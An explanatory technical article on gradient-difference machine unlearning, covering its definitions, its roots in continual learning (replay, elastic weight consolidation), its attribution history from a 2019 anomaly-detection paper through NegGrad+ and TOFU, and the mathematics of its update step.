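# Gradient-difference unlearning: its origins in continual learning, how it works, and what it does to model outputs

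## What unlearning is and the terms needed to follow it

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained machine-learning model. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never been trained on that data.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning in language models, begins with the example of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article. A language model trained on a crawl of the web may answer factual questions about this person correctly, and the person may want that to stop. European data protection law gives people a right to be forgotten, but a model has no entry for that person that an engineer could delete. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), in a document on the rights of data subjects, therefore divides erasure into two tasks, deleting the personal data used for training and deleting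 the influence of that data on the model.

The obvious way to do the second job is to discard the model and train a new one on everything except the article. The new model can't retain anything from the article because it never trained on it. But language models train on trillions of tokens, and the developer would have to start over for each new request. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls retraining computationally intractable for large language models. A variant that takes less computation, known as SISA training, splits the data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so a request requires retraining only the sub-models that used the deleted data. In the survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) judge SISA rarely practical for modern language models because the developer must build the training pipeline around it from the beginning and store far more. Most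 methods for language models instead adjust the finished model, and gradient difference is one of the simplest of these adjustments.

### Loss, gradient, descent and ascent

At every point in a text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The text itself contains the token that really does come next. The loss measures how little probability the model gave to the real one:

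$$L(\theta; x) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the next token, added up over the text. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.9, about 4.6 at probability 0.01, and about 13.8 at one in a million. The loss cannot fall below zero, but it has no upper limit.

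The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone went up slightly. Ordinary training takes descent steps, which move every weight a little way against its entry:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$, a small number, sets the step size. The gradient describes how the loss changes only near the current weights, so training recomputes it after each step. An ascent step replaces the minus sign with a plus, which raises the loss and makes the text less probable under the model. Unlearning by gradient ascent takes only these steps, on the unwanted data. Gradient difference subtracts the loss on data the model should forget from the loss on data it should keep, and minimises the result. Each update therefore descends on the loss for the data to keep and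 ascends on the loss for the data to forget.

### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set is the data whose influence the model should lose. The retain set is the remaining training data, on which the model should perform as before. For a model trained on the web, the full retain set is too large to run through again, so in practice the term also refers to a sample of it.

TOFU is a small example of this setup. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then trained existing language models further on this material. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the retain set covers the rest. Because the authors are fictional, the experimenters know exactly where the model learned about them. They can also produce the ideal result, a model trained without the forgotten authors, because they only have to repeat the last,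 short stage of training.

A model trained without the forget set is the retrained model, and the formal definitions of unlearning all refer to it. Write $A(D)$ for the result of running the training procedure $A$ on the dataset $D$, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. An unlearning procedure $U$ is exact if

$$U(A(D), D_f) \;\text{ has the same distribution as }\; A(D_r)$$

The definition uses distributions because training is partly random. Two runs on identical data start from different weights, see the examples in a different order and produce somewhat different models. Since there is no single correct retrained model, exactness means that every possible outcome is as likely after unlearning as after retraining. Liu, Liu and Stone (2022) point out in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* that a training procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same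 useless model also satisfies this definition. Exact unlearning is therefore useful only if the model also performs well on the retain set.

Approximate unlearning relaxes "same" to "close". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing for stricter use of the term, give the general form: choose a distance between distributions and a tolerance $\tau$, and require the unlearned and retrained distributions to lie within $\tau$ of each other. One popular version comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much an output may reveal about any one record. It requires, for every set $S$ of possible models, that

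$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] + \delta$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, exact unlearning returns. The distance may concern the weights or only the model's behaviour on some set of prompts. What stays fixed, as Yoon and colleagues stress, is the comparison with retraining. They class gradient ascent as a way of suppressing outputs, one that carries no general guarantee of matching the retrained model.

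The retrained model often predicts many examples in the forget set correctly, even though it was trained without them. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model trained with an example predicts it correctly, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "chair", a model trained on it may repeat that label, while a model trained without it will almost certainly predict "cat". The score is therefore high, and removing the example should change the prediction. A correctly labelled, ordinary photograph of a cat scores near zero because the retrained model can classify it correctly from the other cats it was trained on. Forgetting that photograph should leave the model more or less unchanged.

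This matters for any method built on ascent. The target is the loss that the retrained model would have on the forget set, which may be only slightly higher than the current loss. Ascent steps are computed without that target, so they can overshoot it. Overshooting is also a failure, and Liu and colleagues point out that it can compromise privacy. A model that has learned related material should do fairly well on the forgotten data. If it answers at random only on that data, an observer can infer that it once learned the data and that someone asked for the data to be removed.

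### Forgetting by accident, and two defences

Continual learning is the study of how a model can learn from a changing stream of data, one task after another, without losing what it learned earlier. Neural networks trained on something new tend to lose the old material quickly and drastically. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is the unwanted counterpart of unlearning. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the damage would be mild, since many small weight changes might mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed otherwise with simple networks. Forgetting happens because, when a network trains on the second task alone, the loss does not measure harm to the first. Lack of capacity is not the cause,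 since the same network can usually learn both tasks if the training data mixes them.

An unlearning update also trains the model further on a narrow set of data, so it carries the same risk. Two defences from continual learning appear repeatedly in the unlearning literature.

Rehearsal, also called replay, brings the old data back. The developer keeps some examples from earlier tasks and adds the loss on them to the loss on the new task:

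$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + L_{\text{replay}}(\theta)$$

often with weights on the two terms. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) credits the idea to Robins in 1995, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replay the most widely adopted defence. The stored sample can be small, because keeping a skill takes less training than acquiring it. For language models it need not even be stored. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a tiny model on addition, then on reversing digits, sorting them and adding modulo 1000. With ordinary training each new task wiped out the earlier ones. When the model generated its own examples of the old tasks and trained on those as well, the forgetting disappeared. Rehearsal does have a limit, which they found in small models trained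 on so much text that they had little capacity left. Such a model could take in new material only by giving up some of the old.

The other defence needs no old data during the new training. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation, usually shortened to EWC. Suppose the network has finished learning task A, and write $d_i$ for how far weight $i$ has moved since then. Training on task B, whose own loss is $L_B$, minimises

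$$L_{\text{EWC}} = L_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda \sum_i F_i\, d_i^2$$

They compare the added term to a spring that ties each weight to its old value. The number $F_i$ is the stiffness of the spring on weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts overall. The stiffness comes from the Fisher information, which is the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities with respect to that weight, taken over the old data. It is large where a small change in the weight would change the outputs a lot. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if $F_i$ is 100, and 0.00005 if $F_i$ is 0.01. Training on task B therefore mainly changes weights that matter little for task A. In their experiments on handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task, the network could not learn the new task properly when every weight had the same stiffness,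 but it learned the new task and kept the old ones when the stiffness varied by weight.

*On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) shows that the penalties may count data from earlier tasks twice when there are more than two tasks. There are also several shortcuts for computing the Fisher information. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares them on a set of small photographs split into five tasks. Average accuracy after all five tasks was 69.5% with no protection, 84.9% with the exact computation, and 83.4% with what is probably the most common shortcut.

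EWC helps there, but facts in language models are a harder case. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on biographies of 20,000 new ones. Before the second round of training, one model with half a billion weights had about 95% accuracy on the first token of an answer about the original people. Unprotected training on the new people reduced that to 25%. Training with EWC at three different strengths left it between 13% and 23%, no better than training without EWC. When actual biographies of the original people made up a tenth of the training mix, accuracy stayed at 94%.

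Their explanation, derived for a single-layer model, is that the penalty slows the weights' movement toward the new solution without changing where they end up, whereas replaying old data means the solution has to fit that data too. The facts were synthetic and the models small, so the result does not show that weight penalties are useless everywhere, but it is a good reason to expect replay to work better. Gradient difference uses old data in its retain-set term, which is a form of rehearsal.

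### Privacy, copyright and dangerous knowledge

A person who wants to remove their biography from a model, a publisher who wants to remove a novel and a safety team that wants to remove knowledge of weapons could all run the same unlearning code, but they should not all run the same test afterwards.

For privacy, the retrained model is the right comparison, because the person objects to the use of their data. A common check is a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training set. Yoon and colleagues say that MUSE, another benchmark for language models, runs such attacks on both the unlearned and the retrained model and compares the results. Even a good match may not satisfy the law. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* expresses doubt that approximate methods meet the standard of complete and permanent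 erasure in some privacy statutes, and says that AI companies seem to have turned to filtering personal data out of the results instead.

The usual worry about copyrighted text is that the model will reproduce it. MUSE tests for this by measuring how much the model's output overlaps with the original wording. It also tests whether the model still knows the content, which is a much stronger demand, since a model that never trained on a novel might still name its hero correctly from reviews. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore question whether every method should have to pass every MUSE test. Yoon and colleagues also object that both tests count less overlap as better, without comparing it to the overlap the retrained model would show. A model that refuses every question would score well even though it would barely resemble the retrained model.

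When the goal is to remove dangerous knowledge, the forget set is only a sample of documents on, say, biological weapons, and the model must also lose what it learned from documents that nobody listed. Retraining without the sample would leave most of that knowledge in place. Triantafillou and colleagues propose a different reference, a model trained without any example of the unwanted behaviour, though they grant that developers often cannot identify all the examples. Membership inference is not a suitable test here, since a model can pass it on the forget set and still retain knowledge of the subject. The WMDP benchmark measures accuracy on questions about biological, chemical and cyber security hazards, where lower is better. But a low score under ordinary questioning is weak evidence of removal when somebody may try to recover the knowledge. Yoon and colleagues list experiments in which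 paraphrased questions, a little further training, or storing the weights at lower precision recovered material that had seemed gone.

The two position papers agree that these are different problems but disagree about which one to call "unlearning". Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting the influence of a specified dataset. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. Most of the literature uses one word for both, so a claim that a method "unlearns" means little unless the reader knows which test the method passed.

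## Where the method came from

A 2019 paper about computer security contained a loss that adds the error on some data and subtracts the error on other data, but the name "gradient difference" did not appear until 2024. Between those years, several groups in continual learning and machine unlearning worked on deliberate forgetting, many without citing one another. The paper that researchers usually cite for gradient difference dates from this period, but it does not contain this loss.

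### Correcting an anomaly detector

In *Lifelong Anomaly Detection Through Unlearning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2019) set out to improve software that monitors a computer system for attacks and faults. Such a detector often trains only on normal events because examples of abnormal ones are scarce. On system logs, it works much like a language model. It reads the recent events, assigns a probability to each possible next event, and raises an alarm if the actual next event had a probability below a threshold such as 0.1%.

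A detector of this kind can generalise too far. In one of the paper's examples, the training data contains a user who logs in, runs a program and exits, and another who does the same with a game. The processor is busy afterwards in both cases, so the model may learn to treat a busy processor as normal whatever the user ran. If a third user opens only a notepad and the processor is busy afterwards, the cause may be an attack that left no entry in the log, but the detector raises no alarm. An administrator can report the miss, but ordinary training cannot use the report because it can only make events more probable.

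Du and colleagues therefore reversed the sign and trained the model to raise its loss on the missed event. Write $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$ for normal events and $x_t$ for the missed anomaly. The loss to minimise is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} L(x_i) - L(x_t)$$

This has the form of gradient difference, with the normal events as the retain set and the anomaly as the forget set, but its purpose is different because the anomaly was never in the training data. They contrast their method with the machine unlearning of Cao and Yang (2015), which removes examples that a model did train on. Their model has to lose a wrong generalisation, which retraining without the anomaly would leave in place. Their original detector missed 922 anomalies. A detector retrained on the original data plus the normal events that had set off false alarms missed 2,236, and one updated by unlearning missed 32.

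Du and colleagues introduced the formula mainly to show what goes wrong with it. An ordinary loss cannot fall below zero, so if a sum of such losses is small, every one of them is small. The subtracted term has no lower limit, so an optimiser can keep lowering the total by making the anomaly ever less probable, even while the loss on normal events climbs. The resulting detector may flag everything. Du and colleagues called this "exploding loss" and thought it unique to anomaly detection, but language models can also collapse under gradient ascent, which *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) blames on the method's "inherently divergent nature". The other danger Du and colleagues named was catastrophic forgetting, since the detector is updated with every report and each update can undo earlier ones.

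To stop the loss from exploding, they put a cap on it. For a missed anomaly the model minimises

$$\max\bigl(0,\; B - L(x_t)\bigr)$$

where $B$ is a fixed bound. While the loss is below $B$, this expression has the same gradient as $-L(x_t)$. Once the loss reaches $B$, the expression is flat at zero and the ascent stops. They recommend a bound of about twice the loss at which the detector raises an alarm, because with a bound exactly at the alarm level the optimiser could settle just short of it.

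They also cut the learning rate to about 1% of the original training rate. During ascent the gradient can grow, so a rate that was safe for training may be far too large. In ordinary training the gradient shrinks as the loss nears a minimum, which makes the steps smaller.

To limit catastrophic forgetting, the paper borrows the penalty from elastic weight consolidation, which it credits to Kirkpatrick and colleagues. It uses a small memory set to compute how strongly the penalty resists changes to each weight. This set contains a random sample of normal data kept back from training and every event an administrator has labelled so far.

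The complete method doesn't keep training the model on the old normal data. After each reported miss, it minimises the capped term plus the weight penalty, and the old data only affects how strongly the penalty resists changes to each weight. Du and colleagues warned about the formula that looks like gradient difference, and the method they recommend replaces half of it.

Their experiments show how much the warning mattered. The largest dataset, a log from a distributed file system, had 553,366 normal and 16,838 abnormal test sessions. The next table gives the results at different learning rates when the detector corrected its misses but not its false alarms. The original training used a rate of 0.1.

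| Learning rate for unlearning | False alarms | Missed anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 1,268 | 575 |
| 0.0002 | 3,061 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 3,427 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 449,525 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 552,654 | 1 |

At the original learning rate, one step per missed anomaly made the detector flag all but 712 of the normal sessions. Optimisers that rescale each step according to recent gradients did not help. Two of them, Adam and RMSProp, each produced 552,654 false alarms at the learning rate used in training.

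The cap had a narrow useful range. At a different alarm threshold, the detector began with 877 false alarms and 922 misses. A cap of 5 stopped the ascent too early and left 1,049 misses. A cap of 10 reduced misses to 8 but raised false alarms to 2,593. A cap of 15 eliminated misses but raised false alarms to 39,828.

The weight penalty protected what the detector had already learned. Du and colleagues ran the updated detector on the 4,855 normal sessions from its training data. At one threshold, it raised 3,026 false alarms without the penalty and 37 with it. The penalty's strength had to vary by weight, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues had also found. On the test data, the detector had 782 misses when the penalty was equally strong for all weights and 32 when it varied, with little difference in false alarms. Too strong a penalty hindered the unlearning. On a set of credit card transactions,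 unlearning reduced missed frauds from 90 to 43 with a moderate penalty, but only to 79 with one ten times as strong.

With every component on, including the correction of false alarms, both kinds of error on the file-system log fell by about three quarters at the threshold used in the cap experiment. The networks were small and each update concerned a single event, but the results show that ascent can work if it takes small steps and stops early, and that otherwise a single step can ruin a model.

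### Forgetting by omission

A developer who protects a model's old knowledge during training can make the model forget some of it by removing that protection. Shibata, Irie and colleagues (2021) did this in *Learning with Selective Forgetting* for image classifiers that learn one group of classes after another. At each stage, the classifier must keep some old classes and forget others. For example, a face recognition system at an office entrance does not need to remember staff who have moved to another department. The developer cannot use the old photographs once a new stage begins, and so cannot rehearse the classes to keep or take gradient ascent steps on the classes to delete.

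Their solution gives each class a "mnemonic code", an image made of randomly coloured squares. While the network learns a class, it trains on both the original photographs and versions blended with the code in random proportions, so it learns to link the code with the class. The developer then keeps the codes and discards the photographs. In the next stage of training, the developer includes codes only for the classes the network should keep. Catastrophic forgetting removes the classes whose codes were left out.

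The total loss has four terms: a loss on the new photographs, a loss on the blended images, a loss on the codes of the kept classes, and a penalty that protects the kept classes. All four are added, so no part of the training drives up the loss on a deleted class.

The test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, used five stages of 20 classes each and marked 30% of the classes for deletion. Training with no protection lost about 75 percentage points of accuracy on the classes to delete, but kept only 40% accuracy on the classes to retain. Learning without Forgetting, a standard continual learning method that trains a network to keep giving its old outputs, kept 79% accuracy on the classes to retain, but lost only about 10 points on the classes to delete. The best version of the mnemonic codes kept 75% and lost 84 points. Omission can therefore be selective if the developer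 prepared a separate code for every class during the original training. This condition makes the method hard to apply to an existing language model that was trained without such codes.

Shibata and colleagues describe their study as the first, to their knowledge, to consider this forgetting problem in lifelong learning. Du and colleagues had used both "lifelong" and "unlearning" in a title two years earlier, but Shibata and colleagues do not cite them, so the shared vocabulary is not evidence that the later work grew out of the earlier one.

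### Deleting a separate network

In the next paper, Liu and colleagues do cite its predecessor, by Shibata and colleagues, as the only earlier study they know of on a similar problem, but they object to its goal. Shibata and colleagues count deletion as successful when the model gives a wrong label to every image from a deleted class. Liu and colleagues argue that mislabeling every image reveals the deletion.

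Their motivating case is a household robot that learns to help with its owner's medical treatment. After recovering, the owner expects a visitor and wants the robot to show no sign of the treatment. If the robot's other skills should help with the treatment task, chance-level performance on that task reveals the deletion. Systematic error is an even clearer sign, because a classifier needs some information about the right answers to be wrong more often than chance.

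The objection holds for privacy but not for every purpose. For example, a developer who wants a model never to repeat a harmful association may be content with maximum error.

Liu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by keeping removable knowledge out of the main network. The user marks each task as one to learn permanently or temporarily. For a temporary task, the system copies the main network and trains only the copy. If the user later decides to keep the task, the system trains the main network to reproduce the copy's outputs on a few stored examples. If the user wants the task forgotten, the system deletes the copy and the examples. This unlearning is exact because the main network never trained on the task, and it uses no gradient or loss on the forgotten data. However, the method needs a complete extra network for each temporary task, and the user has to decide before training which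 tasks might need to be forgotten.

The closest methods to gradient difference in the paper are Experience Replay and DER++ (Dark Experience Replay++), which it uses for comparison. Experience Replay keeps training the network on stored examples from earlier tasks. DER++ does the same and also trains the network to match the outputs it gave for those examples when it first learned them. Neither method was designed for forgetting, so Liu and colleagues adapted them. They removed the stored examples of the unwanted task, kept training on the rest, and pushed the network towards giving every class equal probability on the unwanted task.

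Like gradient difference, this training has one part that preserves knowledge and another that removes it. The removal part trains the network toward a uniform prediction and stops pushing once the network reaches it. With ten classes, that prediction gives the right class a probability of 0.1 and a loss of about 2.3. Gradient difference subtracts the loss instead, which sets no such stopping point.

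They tested all the methods on Perm-MNIST, five tasks built from shuffled digits like those in the experiments of Kirkpatrick and colleagues. The systems learned the five tasks in sequence and had to forget two of them. To judge the forgetting, Liu and colleagues trained reference models that had never learned the two tasks. They measured differences between outputs with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. Let $I$ be the average distance between two reference models, which differ only through chance, and $A$ the average distance between an unlearned model and a reference model. They define

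$$\text{JS-ratio} = \frac{|A - I|}{I}$$

A ratio near zero means that an unlearned model differs from the reference models about as much as they differ from one another. The method with separate networks had a ratio of 0.13. For DER++ with the push towards uniform predictions, $I$ was 0.07, $A$ was 0.66, and the ratio was 8.82. Accuracy on the remaining tasks was almost the same, at 93.5% and 93.9%. The method of Shibata and colleagues had a ratio of 7.49, so forgetting by omission also left a detectable difference from the reference models.

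Elastic weight consolidation had the highest ratio, 13.73, because its reference models were more alike, which made the denominator smaller. Its models were no further from their references than those of DER++. On another benchmark, which splits ten classes of photographs into five tasks, the ratio for DER++ was only 1.11, and 60% of its distances fell within the range found among reference models. The leak was therefore much easier to see in some settings than in others. None of the comparison methods used gradient ascent. The privacy argument applies to gradient difference, since ascent can push a model well past uniform predictions, but the experiments did not measure that.

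### NegGrad+ and the first language-model papers

Researchers who worked on unlearning for image classifiers reached the combination of ascent and descent by a different route. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, started from a known baseline called NegGrad, which is gradient ascent on the forget set alone. They added ordinary training on the retain set and named the result NegGrad+, calling it "our proposed enhancement". *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) describes the same method with a weight $\beta$ that recovers ordinary fine-tuning at 1 and NegGrad at 0. That amounts to minimising

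$$\beta\, L(D_r) - (1-\beta)\, L(D_f)$$

where $D_r$ is the retain set and $D_f$ the forget set. At $\beta = \tfrac12$ this is half of the retain-set loss minus the forget-set loss, and the factor of one half changes only the size of the steps. NegGrad+ and gradient difference are therefore the same method up to the choice of weight.

Kurmanji and colleagues proposed NegGrad+ as a stronger baseline for evaluating their own algorithm, SCRUB, and asked other researchers to report it too. SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to stay close to the original's predictions on the retain set and to move away from them on the forget set. It also trains the copy on the correct labels of the retain set. Because the aims for the two sets conflicted and made the loss oscillate, Kurmanji and colleagues alternated rounds of updates on the two sets and finished with extra rounds on the retain set.

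NegGrad+ balanced forgetting and accuracy reasonably well, but did worse on harder tests. In one experiment, the labels of 100 training images were swapped between two classes, and those images became the forget set. On test images, the original model confused the two classes 92 times on average. After NegGrad+ it still did so 69 times, compared with about 20 after SCRUB and 18 for the retrained model. Another test used a membership inference attack, in which 50% accuracy means that the attacker is guessing. After a model had unlearned a whole class with NegGrad+, the attacker was right 70% of the time, hardly less than the 71% with no unlearning. For the retrained model, the figure was 49%.

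They also considered the danger of forgetting too much. When SCRUB had to forget 100 images from a class and keep the rest, the attack succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 65% against the untouched model. Their remedy, which they call rewinding, saves a copy of the model after each round, then goes back to the copy whose error on the forget set best matches the final model's error on similar images outside the training data. Rewinding lowered the attack's success rate to 59%. They recommend it only for privacy, because when removing biases they want the error on the forget set to be as high as possible.

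Continual learning plays little part in this line of work. Kurmanji and colleagues mention it as a related field but distinguish it from unlearning, arguing that a model can get worse at a task without losing the influence of particular training examples.

Unlearning in language models began with gradient ascent alone, without a retain set. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) took models with 125 million to 2.7 billion weights and maximised the usual next-token loss on 200-token passages that the models could recite. They protected the models with a stopping rule, which counts a passage as forgotten once the model reproduces it less well than it reproduces unseen text on average. They reported little or no loss of general ability in the larger models, though forgetting many passages at once did substantial damage. They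 placed the method within machine unlearning and believed they were the first to unlearn specific token sequences in language models.

A year later Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, used gradient ascent to stop a model from giving harmful answers. As with the anomaly detector, the examples to forget need not come from the training data, and they state that they do not aim to match a retrained model. They credit gradient ascent to Thudi and colleagues (2022) and describe it as reverting the change that training made, which overstates its effect. Kurmanji and colleagues note that a one-step reversal proposed by Thudi and colleagues removes only the effect of the first pass of training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, also states that ascent on the forget set is not the inverse of the original training.

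When Yao and colleagues used ascent alone, their model soon produced nonsense even in reply to harmless questions. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) summarises their full method as ascent on the unwanted answers, training towards random answers to the same prompts, and a penalty on the retain set. The penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model. Without the random answers, this method would differ from gradient difference only in training the model to keep its original predictions on the retain set, rather than training it on the actual text.

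### How the loss got its name

By the end of 2023, then, the two halves of the method were well known, and NegGrad+ had already joined them. The current name comes from Maini and colleagues, who needed baselines for the TOFU benchmark. After gradient ascent they list a method called Gradient Difference and give its loss as

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w)$$

where $S_F$ is the forget set, $S_R$ the retain set and $w$ the model's weights. To limit the computation, they draw one random example from the retain set for each example in the forget set. For the method itself they cite Liu, Liu and Stone (2022).

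They do not explain the citation. The replay baselines are the most likely reason for it, since they combine rehearsal with a push to forget, but they push towards uniform predictions and the formula does not appear there. A reader who follows the reference finds a proposal to delete separately stored networks and an argument against making a model as wrong as possible. That argument counts against the loss that now carries the citation, at least when the purpose is privacy.

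Maini and colleagues also cite a closer source, *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, in which Kurmanji and colleagues describe the same combination in words, but they cite it for the difficulty of evaluating unlearning. They mention Yao and colleagues only in connection with removing bad behaviour, and they do not cite Du and colleagues or Shibata and colleagues.

Later papers disagree about whom to credit. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) credits NegGrad+ to Kurmanji and colleagues, and a variant called "advanced NegGrad", which also trains on the retained data, to Choi and Na (2023). *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) credits NegGrad+ to Liu and colleagues (2023), although it cites Kurmanji and colleagues for SCRUB in the same sentence. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*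 (2025) credits Jang and colleagues with gradient ascent, and Maini and colleagues, along with several others, with adding a retain-set loss. Anyone comparing results across papers has to go by the formula and the weights, because neither the name nor the citation reliably identifies the method.

The documented chains of influence are short. Du and colleagues took their weight penalty from elastic weight consolidation. Liu and colleagues responded to Shibata and colleagues, whose method they used as a baseline. Kurmanji and colleagues extended NegGrad, and Maini and colleagues cited Liu and colleagues. These citations link gradient difference to continual learning, but the loss was not passed down through them. Researchers could add a retain-set term without having learned about rehearsal from that field.

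The 2019 paper on anomaly detection has the formula closest to the later method's, and its capped loss resembles later attempts to bound the ascent. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) does something similar to the 2019 paper's small learning rate, setting the step size for the forget set to a fraction of the step size for the retain set to limit instability. These ideas may well have been discovered independently, since anyone who subtracts an unbounded loss soon runs into the same problem, and slowing the ascent or stopping it early is an obvious thing to try.

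## How the objective works, step by step

Gradient difference minimises $L(\theta) = L_r(\theta) - L_f(\theta)$, the average loss on the retain set minus the average loss on the forget set. Both terms use the next-token loss from the model's original training. For TOFU's question-answer pairs, Maini and colleagues compute this loss only on the answer, with the question as the prompt. They average it over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers in each set, so longer answers and larger sets get no extra weight.

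Many implementations weight the two terms. NegGrad+ multiplies the retain loss by $\beta$ and the forget loss by $1-\beta$. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) and *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) multiply only the retain loss, by a factor $\lambda$. The two forms give the same relative weights when $\lambda = \beta/(1-\beta)$, so $\beta = 0.9$ corresponds to $\lambda = 9$.

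### One training step

Write $r$ for the gradient of the retain loss and $f$ for the gradient of the forget loss. One step of the method then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples from the forget set.
2. Draw the same number of examples at random from the retain set.
3. Run the model on both batches and compute $L_f$ and $L_r$.
4. Compute the gradient of $L_r - L_f$, which is $r - f$.
5. Update the weights: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(r - f)$.

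Because the two batches are equal in size, training uses little of the retain set when the forget set is small. When the forget set is 1% of TOFU (40 questions), five passes through it use at most 200 of the 3,960 retained questions, or about 5%. When it is 10%, five passes use at most 2,000 of 3,600.

Five passes through the 400 questions of the largest forget set take only about 63 steps with batches of 32. Maini and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight's step. The plain update in step 5 leaves out this rescaling, which makes the update's effects easier to derive.

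### Alternating steps and the KL variant

Some implementations take an ascent step on a forget batch and then a separate descent step on a retain batch. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss, which describes how the retain gradient changes as the weights move. Up to terms in $\eta^2$, the two steps together move the weights by

$$\eta\,(f - r) - \eta^2 H f$$

The first part is the joint step. The second part arises because the descent step computes its retain gradient after the ascent step, so it can respond to damage the ascent has just done. At a small learning rate this correction is tiny, so there is little reason to expect alternation to behave very differently from the joint step. *UNO* (2025) tested alternating ascent and descent on generative models and found that it did not prevent catastrophic forgetting.

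A developer can also run the two parts separately. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes a version with two passes of ascent on the forget set, followed by ordinary training on the retain set. Nothing counteracts the ascent while it is happening, so the later training has to repair the damage. For an image classifier, the paper used a learning rate of 0.001 during the ascent and up to 0.1 afterwards, a difference of up to a hundredfold, like the one Du and colleagues recommended for their anomaly detector. For a model of Shakespeare's text, the rates were 0.05 and 0.1.

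The other common variant replaces the retain loss with a KL divergence, the measure of changed predictions that Yao and colleagues also used. Write $p^0$ for the original model's probabilities and $p$ for those of the model during unlearning. Maini and colleagues minimise

$$-L_f(\theta) + \text{average of } \sum_v p^0_v \log\frac{p^0_v}{p_v}$$

where the average runs over the token positions in the retain data and the sum over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) writes the divergence the other way round, with $p$ and $p^0$ exchanged.

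The plain retain loss trains the model towards the token that comes next in the retain data. The KL term trains it to keep the original model's probabilities for every token. In Maini and colleagues' version, the derivative of the KL term with respect to the raw score of token $v$ is $p_v - p^0_v$. Unlearning starts from an exact copy of the original model, so this difference is zero at first and the first update is pure ascent. The KL term has an effect only after the predictions on the retain data have begun to drift.

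The KL term may still protect the model better once that happens. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used gradients to estimate how strongly each term preserved performance on retained data, and the KL term had the stronger effect. This comparison used a milder forgetting loss than ascent. When they combined the KL term with ascent to remove 5% of TOFU, the benchmark's overall score for retained abilities fell to zero on both of their models, from 0.52 and 0.63.

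### What ascent does to one token

Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Let $y$ be the token that really comes next in the forget data. The loss on it is

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

The derivative of this loss is $-(1-p_y)$ with respect to the target's logit $z_y$, and $p_v$ with respect to the logit of any other token $v$. Ascent adds $\eta$ times the derivative:

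$$z_y \leftarrow z_y - \eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad z_v \leftarrow z_v + \eta\,p_v$$

The target logit therefore falls in proportion to $1-p_y$, and every other logit rises in proportion to its current probability. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) derives this rule and uses it to criticise gradient ascent.

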